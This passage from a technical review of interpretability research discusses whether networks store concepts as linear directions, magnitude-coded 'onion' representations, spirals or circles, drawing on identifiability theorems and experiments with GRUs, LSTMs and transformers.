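Another worry is that researchers can find any structure they look for if their analysis is flexible enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study methods that translate a network's states into an algorithm's variables and test the translation with swaps. They prove that if the translation can be any reversible nonlinear function, then under fairly weak assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, they achieved 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, in a task about which of two people receives something. The translation failed on names that were not in its training data.

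The onion edit is far more restricted than that. For 64 units, it has 2,176 adjustable numbers, from 30 symbol vectors and four scale vectors with 64 entries each. The rotation in the position-subspace test has 2,016 degrees of freedom, plus 640 numbers that assign coordinates to positions. So the onion edit worked with no more flexibility than the position-subspace edit, which failed. The onion edit can also fail, and reached only 41% on the 64-unit networks trained without feedback. Fitting the scale at some positions and predicting the edits at others would be a harder test, but Csordás and colleagues don't report one.

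*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear methods can have this problem too. Even a rotation can pick out spurious features, such as a neuron that plays no causal role in the model's normal behaviour. At 1,024 units, a rotation has more than 500,000 degrees of freedom, so if anything, this objection weakens the evidence for subspaces in the wide networks more than the evidence for onions in the small ones.

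### How many dimensions a linear memory needs

A linear memory for the repeat task has to distinguish 270 yes-or-no features, one for each combination of symbol and position, with at most nine active at once. An onion has to distinguish only 30 directions, and Csordás and colleagues think this is why the small networks learn it instead. Recent theorems about linearly readable features support the general idea but can't be used to predict the width at which a network should switch between the two.

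The bound of Garg and colleagues, which grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, also holds when a probe only has to separate yes-or-no features with a threshold, so giving probes a threshold or a ReLU doesn't avoid it. But the bound's constant is unspecified, so we can't use it to check whether 64 dimensions are too few. The version for probes with small errors doesn't cover a task of this size. With nine of 270 features active, it applies only if the allowed error is above 3.67, but the features lie between −1 and 1.

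Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that the square comes from demanding success for every possible combination of active features. For one fixed combination and randomly chosen directions, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log m is enough with high probability, where k is the number of active features and m the total. This result has an explicit constant. Without noise, the condition is

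d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ),

where d is the number of dimensions, ε the allowed error and δ the probability of failure. For the repeat task, an error of 0.5 and a 10% chance of failure give 619 dimensions. The construction that Garg and colleagues use for their guarantee, which holds for every combination, needs about 7,300.

Both figures are larger than 270, the number of dimensions that would give each feature its own direction and avoid interference. The guarantees only become useful when features greatly outnumber dimensions. The GRUs without feedback already had position subspaces at 128 units, so the figure of 619 probably doesn't explain why these subspaces otherwise appear between 256 and 512 units.

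### Speech sounds in an LSTM

In the most direct later test, Momeni and colleagues studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older gated design, that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of phonemes, or speech sounds. They measured how much each phoneme changed the network's state.

The size of the change fell with position, as in an onion representation. Networks with random weights showed no such decline, so training produces it. But the direction also changed, so that the same phoneme had similar vectors at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular ones at distant positions. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which, with each position, a phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates by a fixed angle in each of many planes.

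They compared these accounts by changing one phoneme in the state and checking whether the network then produced the expected sequence. When the edit turned a real word into a made-up one, the spiral succeeded 72% of the time, the original onion formula 63%, and swapping position subspaces 0%. A scale that only decays reached 64%, so the rotation accounts for the gain. The spiral came close to the 77% reached with a freely chosen vector for each position.

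The subspace result depends on the test, however. When both the original and the target were real words, subspace swaps worked 57% of the time, while the onion and the spiral were above 99%. The study covers only one network, so it's unclear whether a wider LSTM would develop separate subspaces, as wide GRUs do.

An LSTM has two state vectors, the hidden state and the cell state. The softmax layer takes the hidden state as input, while the cell state affects the output only through a gate and a squashing function. Editing the cell state alone worked almost as well as editing both, and editing the hidden state alone never worked. The memory of the sequence is therefore in the cell state, where the log-odds identity doesn't apply because the softmax layer doesn't take that vector as direct input.

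Momeni and colleagues found a partial parallel in recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. The response to each new phoneme was smaller later in the word, even among equally predictable phonemes. The recordings had too few repetitions to test for rotation.

### State-space models and transformers

Nobody seems to have tested the onion hypothesis in a state-space model or a transformer, although Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could appear in both.

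State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network. Most of them multiply each entry of the state by its own number at every step (Shikder, Dey et al., 2026, *Symmetry in Time*). If that number is real and between 0 and 1, old inputs fade, and if it is complex, they can also rotate. When inputs both fade and rotate, the entry stores them in a spiral.

The order is the reverse of the GRU's. With a constant factor of 0.4, three inputs end up with weights of 0.16, 0.4 and 1, so the newest has the largest weight. This would suit a network that had to repeat a sequence backwards. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites a finding that the influence of a token in Mamba, a state-space model, falls exponentially with distance. To give the oldest token the largest weight, a model would have to write each new token with a smaller magnitude than the last. Mamba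 could in principle do this, because its factors depend on the input.

Transformers have less need for such a code, because attention gives them access to the earlier tokens. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained several kinds of network to read some tokens and then produce the same number. GRUs and LSTMs kept a running count that rose during the input and fell during the output. Two-layer transformers instead recomputed the answer from the input tokens at each step. A transformer that repeats a sequence could also look up each token when it has to output it.

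Transformers also normalise their hidden states, but magnitude codes can still work because normalising rescales the whole vector and preserves the proportions within it. Vompa notes that normalisation multiplies a feature and the interference from other features by the same factor. If "a" and "b" have perpendicular directions, the onion for "ab" has coordinates 1 and 0.4. Normalising the vector to length 1 changes these to 0.93 and 0.37, and "a" is still 2.5 times as strong as "b".

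Repeats are a problem again, because the sequences "a", "aa" and "aaa" have coordinates 1, 1.4 and 1.56 along the same direction, and normalisation makes them identical. A network can avoid this by keeping a constant in another coordinate, since normalisation preserves the ratio between the two coordinates. In the one-number memory, normalisation would leave only the sign of h, which determines only x₁.

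Where normalisation happens also matters. In many transformers, each layer takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input, while the stream keeps its magnitudes. The onion probe of Csordás and colleagues similarly normalises the classifier's input but subtracts from the original state. They found that normalising wasn't strictly necessary but made the probe learn much faster. It probably helps by scaling each faint remainder back to full size before classification.

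Vompa provides some evidence that peeling is useful for language models. Subtracting the strongest feature before looking for the next one worked well for recovering features from their hidden states, because the strengths of the active features fall off steeply. The advantage was smaller in image models, where the strengths are more even. Feature strengths vary for many reasons, and Vompa did not test whether any of the strengths mark position.

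## What the output does and does not fix inside the network

The extended log-odds argument depends on the inheritance premise that intermediate layers share the output layer's geometry. Layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which holds a sum when the model is about to name a month, is one case against this premise. A more general objection is that a network can change how it stores information in an intermediate layer without changing any of its predictions.

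### Re-encoding a hidden state

Split a network at an intermediate layer. The part before the split, A, turns a text x into a hidden state h, and the part after it, B, turns h into next-token probabilities. Choose any invertible function φ, meaning that φ never sends two different states to the same place. A second network could apply φ at the end of the first part and undo it at the start of the second:

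B(φ⁻¹(φ(A(x)))) = B(A(x)).

The two networks give every text the same probabilities, so they have the same loss on any data. The loss alone therefore can't favour h over φ(h), even if h represents a concept along a line and φ(h) doesn't.

For example, suppose a concept takes the values 1 to 8, and the value t lies at (t, 0) in a plane. The function φ(a, b) = (a, b + a²) moves these points to (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on, which bends the line into a parabola. The next layer straightens it by subtracting the square of the first coordinate from the second. The bent concept is no longer one-dimensional, but its value can still be read linearly from the first coordinate.

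Another φ that greatly reduces linear readability rotates each state around the origin by a quarter turn for every unit of its length. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 move to (0, 1), (−2, 0), (0, −3) and (4, 0), and the line becomes a spiral. Rotation doesn't change a state's length, so a later layer can measure the length and rotate the state back. But the best linear function of the two coordinates accounts for only 16% of the variance of the eight values.

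The same argument applies to deriving circles from the loss. Some φ moves the seven corners of a heptagon onto a line, and the next layer could undo that as well.

### Why the last layer is different

After the last layer, only the dot products and the softmax remain, and they can't undo a nonlinear distortion of the hidden state. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two networks with a varied enough vocabulary give the same probabilities for every text, their last hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map.

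The proof uses the log-odds identity. In the earlier example with "king", "queen" and "cabbage", the log-odds of "king" over "queen" equal f₂ and those of "king" over "cabbage" equal 2f₁, where f₁ and f₂ are the entries of the first network's hidden state. A second network with the same probabilities must produce the same two log-odds from its own hidden state and difference vectors. If its difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its hidden state must be (f₂, 2f₁). The same linear rule converts every state, so (2, 1) becomes (1, 4).

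With d dimensions, the proof needs d linearly independent difference vectors, which is called the diversity condition. This requires at least d + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the minimum of 769.

In *All or None* (2024), Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues worked out what happens when the condition fails. In their example, three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first entry of the hidden state adds the same amount to all three scores, so it cancels in the softmax. A second network can therefore add a cosine wave to that entry, bending a straight segment of hidden states into a curve, without changing any probability. They proved more generally that two networks, even with different numbers of dimensions, give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their hidden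 states and unembeddings that affect the dot products, while the other parts can differ nonlinearly.

The paper's title refers to a consequence for questions appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?". A network represents such a question linearly if its last hidden state after the text and the question is a fixed linear function, plus a constant, of its last hidden state after the text alone. This relation only has to hold in the directions that matter for the answer. Marconato and colleagues proved that if those directions are among the ones that affect the output, either all networks with the same next-token probabilities represent the question linearly or none do.

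These theorems apply equally to lines and other shapes. A linear map turns a line into a line and a circle into an ellipse, so if two networks make the same predictions, the weekdays can't form a line in one and a circle in the other, at least in the part of the last hidden state that the output uses. But the theorems don't determine how round the circle looks. A linear map can also stretch a flattened simplex into a regular one, so a plot of the seven days could look like a heptagon in one network and nothing like a heptagon in another with identical predictions.

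Real networks never output exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks' predictions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence even when no linear map relates their hidden states.

Weekdays illustrate their construction. Suppose the text always determines the day. One network places the days around a heptagon in calendar order, and another uses the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. If the hidden states have length 30 and the unembeddings have length 1, both networks give the correct day a probability above 99.99%. Their outputs differ only in which wrong days get most of the remaining probability. Yet the best linear map from one heptagon to the other predicts nothing about a day's position.

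Nielsen and colleagues found such mismatches between image classifiers that performed about equally well. They also defined a stricter distance based on how log-odds vary, and proved that networks close by this measure have similar representations. In their tests on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. Texts that leave real doubt, such as the one about bins emptied on Mondays and Thursdays, also constrain representations, because they make more of the log-odds affect the loss. A network that scores well then has less freedom in how it arranges the days.

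Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more linearly related across models than three earlier layers were, as one would expect if the output fixes only the last layer. But the four models also differ in depth, so their earlier layers may be at different stages of the computation. A weak linear match also doesn't show that two layers store the same information in different shapes.

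### Reasons for intermediate layers to be linear anyway

The re-encoding argument shows only that the loss is the same for h and φ(h). A transformer can't undo every φ, and undoing even a simple one uses neurons, so the architecture or the training could still favour linear codes.

Residual connections are the most direct link between early layers and the output. Each layer adds to the running total, so an early hidden state reaches the output unless later layers cancel it. Apart from rescaling by the final normalisation, its contribution to the log-odds of a over b is its dot product with g(a) − g(b). If an early layer stores φ(h) instead of h, some later layer has to add h − φ(h) to remove the difference.

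For the parabola, this correction is −a² in the second coordinate. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two readings of the hidden state, after passing one of them through the function s(a) = a/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Two such neurons can compute the square exactly, because a·s(a) + (−a)·s(−a) = a². However, each layer receives a normalised copy of the state, so the correction is the wrong size unless the network also compensates for the rescaling. Undoing the spiral would take many more neurons, because the layer would have to approximate a rotation that depends on the state's length. If φ scrambled states like a cipher, undoing it could take more computation than the remaining layers can do.

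Residual connections thus support the claim that an early layer's direct contribution to the output is linear in the log-odds. They provide much less evidence about how the network represents the input weekday, because the hidden state at the token "Monday" leads directly to a prediction of the word after "Monday". The answer to a calendar question comes at a later position, which that hidden state can affect only through attention.

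Attention and the feed-forward parts are a second reason, because both start by taking linear functions of the normalised hidden state. Attention also averages over positions, which can make a bend impossible to undo. Suppose attention gives equal weight to two positions whose original states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which average to (0, 0). Bending changes the states to (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 1). Straightening this average gives (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), so the network would have to straighten the states before attention combines them.

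This favours codes from which a linear function can recover what the next layer uses, but those codes don't have to be single directions. The weekday circle, for example, is not. Saurez, Lee and Har's argument from the linear maps between the parts of a transformer doesn't show that codes must be single directions either. Lee and colleagues describe a related idea, that networks prefer to retrieve information "cheaply", as largely speculative.

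The third defence is that gradient descent tends to produce simple codes. Jiang and colleagues' theorem about gradient descent doesn't cover intermediate layers, but Marconato and colleagues give some indirect evidence. Equal predictions guarantee parallel differences between vectors only within the part of the space that affects the output, yet plots of real models' vectors often show such differences. Large distortions elsewhere in the space would dominate these plots, so the distortions must be small. The predictions alone don't keep them small, and Marconato and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training algorithm, the architecture or a number of dimensions that happens to satisfy the diversity condition.

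A code that gradient descent finds easily may not be a line. The small networks that learned modular addition used circles, and small GRUs with feedback learned magnitude-coded "onion" representations even when they were large enough for a mostly linear memory.

The training data also matter. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the language models GPT-J and OLMo in which a linear function could predict the representation of a relation's object from that of its subject when the pair was common in the training data, as with countries and their capitals. The function failed for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Each model has the same softmax, residual connections and optimiser for both relations, so none of these can explain the difference by itself.

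### Linear middles and nonlinear ends

Lee and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that the proofs cover the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. If this structure came from the softmax and spread backwards, it should be clearest in the last layer. In a study of traits such as truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Results for sentiment and political perspective also peaked in the middle. Linear probes for times and places stopped improving about halfway through.

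Several of the nonlinear cases, by contrast, come from the last layer. The survey lists studies of numbers, the periodic table, and how networks represent handwritten digits and the token "an". The list is short, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's study of numbers fits it poorly because GPT-J builds its helix for a sum well before the last layer. The survey lists the weekday and month circles under intermediate layers.

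Even so, the pattern is a problem for the extended log-odds argument. Something other than closeness to the output must make the middle layers linear, and it might also explain linear structure in the last layer. The pattern is also a problem for critics who attribute nonlinear representations to the freedom of intermediate layers. Experiments find the most linear structure where that freedom is greatest, and the freedom can't explain curves in the last layer. The log-odds identity does allow such curves for concepts with more than two values.

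Part of the puzzle may come from how researchers measure linearity. The last hidden state needs to keep only what affects the next token, so a linear probe for truthfulness could do worse there because some of the information has been lost, even if what remains is just as linear. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes at every layer would show whether the information has been lost or has become less linear.

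Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on which feature it is trained to identify. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes correctly identified whether a piece was black or white only 62% to 75% of the time, but at the fourth of seven layers they identified whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent 99% of the time. A piece's colour follows from whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has, but if the model stores these two facts along separate directions, no linear function combines them into the colour.

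The survey therefore proposes that any claim about linear representation should name the model, layer, feature and data, and should distinguish whether a linear function can read the feature from whether the model uses it. It remains an open problem why linear structure is clearest in the middle layers.

### Keeping apart what the next token does not distinguish

A sequence model may also need information that matters only for later tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using artificial token sources that each move between a few internal states. An ideal observer who reads the tokens can't see the source's state, but can keep a probability for each possible state and update it after every token. The researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state.

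One of their sources endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who sees "01" from the middle of the sequence knows that the next bit is random, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the last 0 could equally be the random bit, which is followed by 0, or the start of the pattern, which is followed by 1. The log-odds are zero in both cases. But the bit after next is certain to be 0 after "01" and has only a one in four chance of being 0 after "10".

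The main test of such cases used a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, and many of them lead to the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this source, then fitted a linear map from its hidden states to the belief states. The map failed for every individual layer, including the last, but worked when they joined the hidden states from all layers at the same position into one vector. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but distances between next-token predictions explained them poorly (R² = 0.31).

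This is good evidence that the network as a whole separates belief states that give the same output. The evidence that it arranges them in the predicted shape is weaker, because joining the layers gives the regression many more inputs. In a space with enough dimensions, a linear map can send 36 tight clusters to almost any 36 points. A useful control would be to assign the target points to the wrong belief states and check whether the fit gets worse. Shai and colleagues describe a shuffling control, but it was for a simpler source called Mess3.

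In Mess3, next-token predictions distinguish the belief states, and a linear map recovered their fractal shape from the last layer. The log-odds identity doesn't require the belief state to be linearly recoverable. Each next-token probability is linear in the belief state, but the identity makes the log-odds linear in the last hidden state, and log-odds involve logarithms of those probabilities. With three tokens, the softmax constrains only two of the hidden state's 64 dimensions, so the others can hold a linear copy of the belief state.

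Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that perfectly solves the task with two random bits but doesn't represent the belief states linearly. This is a concrete example of the re-encoding argument, because the predictions are optimal but the internal geometry is different. It also supports the defence based on gradient descent, since the trained network learned a linear code that the task didn't require. However, that code has four dimensions, so it is evidence for linear readability but not for single directions.

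A recurrent network must carry such distinctions in its state to predict perfectly. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that this is less clear for transformers, because they can attend to earlier positions. If transformers do keep information about later tokens, that could partly explain the survey's pattern, since the last layer can discard that information. Shai and colleagues cite a finding that hidden states in the middle layers best predict tokens further ahead. But in their own experiment, no single layer held all the belief states in linear form, so discarding in the last layer can't be the whole explanation.

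### Where each case falls

The table below sorts five cases from the experiments. The log-odds argument does not apply where the token premise fails. In the other cases, the log-odds identity allows the structure that researchers found. For the answer month, it allows up to eleven dimensions.

The next token in the one-number recurrent memory has a single direction even though the constancy premise fails. With the 30 symbols of the repeat task, the binary premise fails too.

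None of the five cases contradicts the log-odds argument itself. The argument is a proof, so an experiment can only show that a premise fails. The extended argument is easier to challenge with experiments because its inheritance premise is a claim about trained networks. Only one of the five cases, the sum at layer 18, contradicts that premise.

| Case | Structure | Log-odds argument | Premise that fails | Inheritance premise |
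| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input weekday, at its own token | Circle | Silent | Binary and token | Untested |
| Answer month, at the last token in late layers | Circle | Permits it | Binary | Compatible |
| Intermediate sum, at the last token in layer 18 | Several circles | Silent | Binary and token | Contradicted |
| Next token in a recurrent memory | Largest magnitude in the onion | Permits it | Constancy, and binary if there are more than two symbols | Not needed |
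| Later tokens in a recurrent memory | Smaller magnitudes in the onion | Silent | Token, until their turn comes | Not needed |
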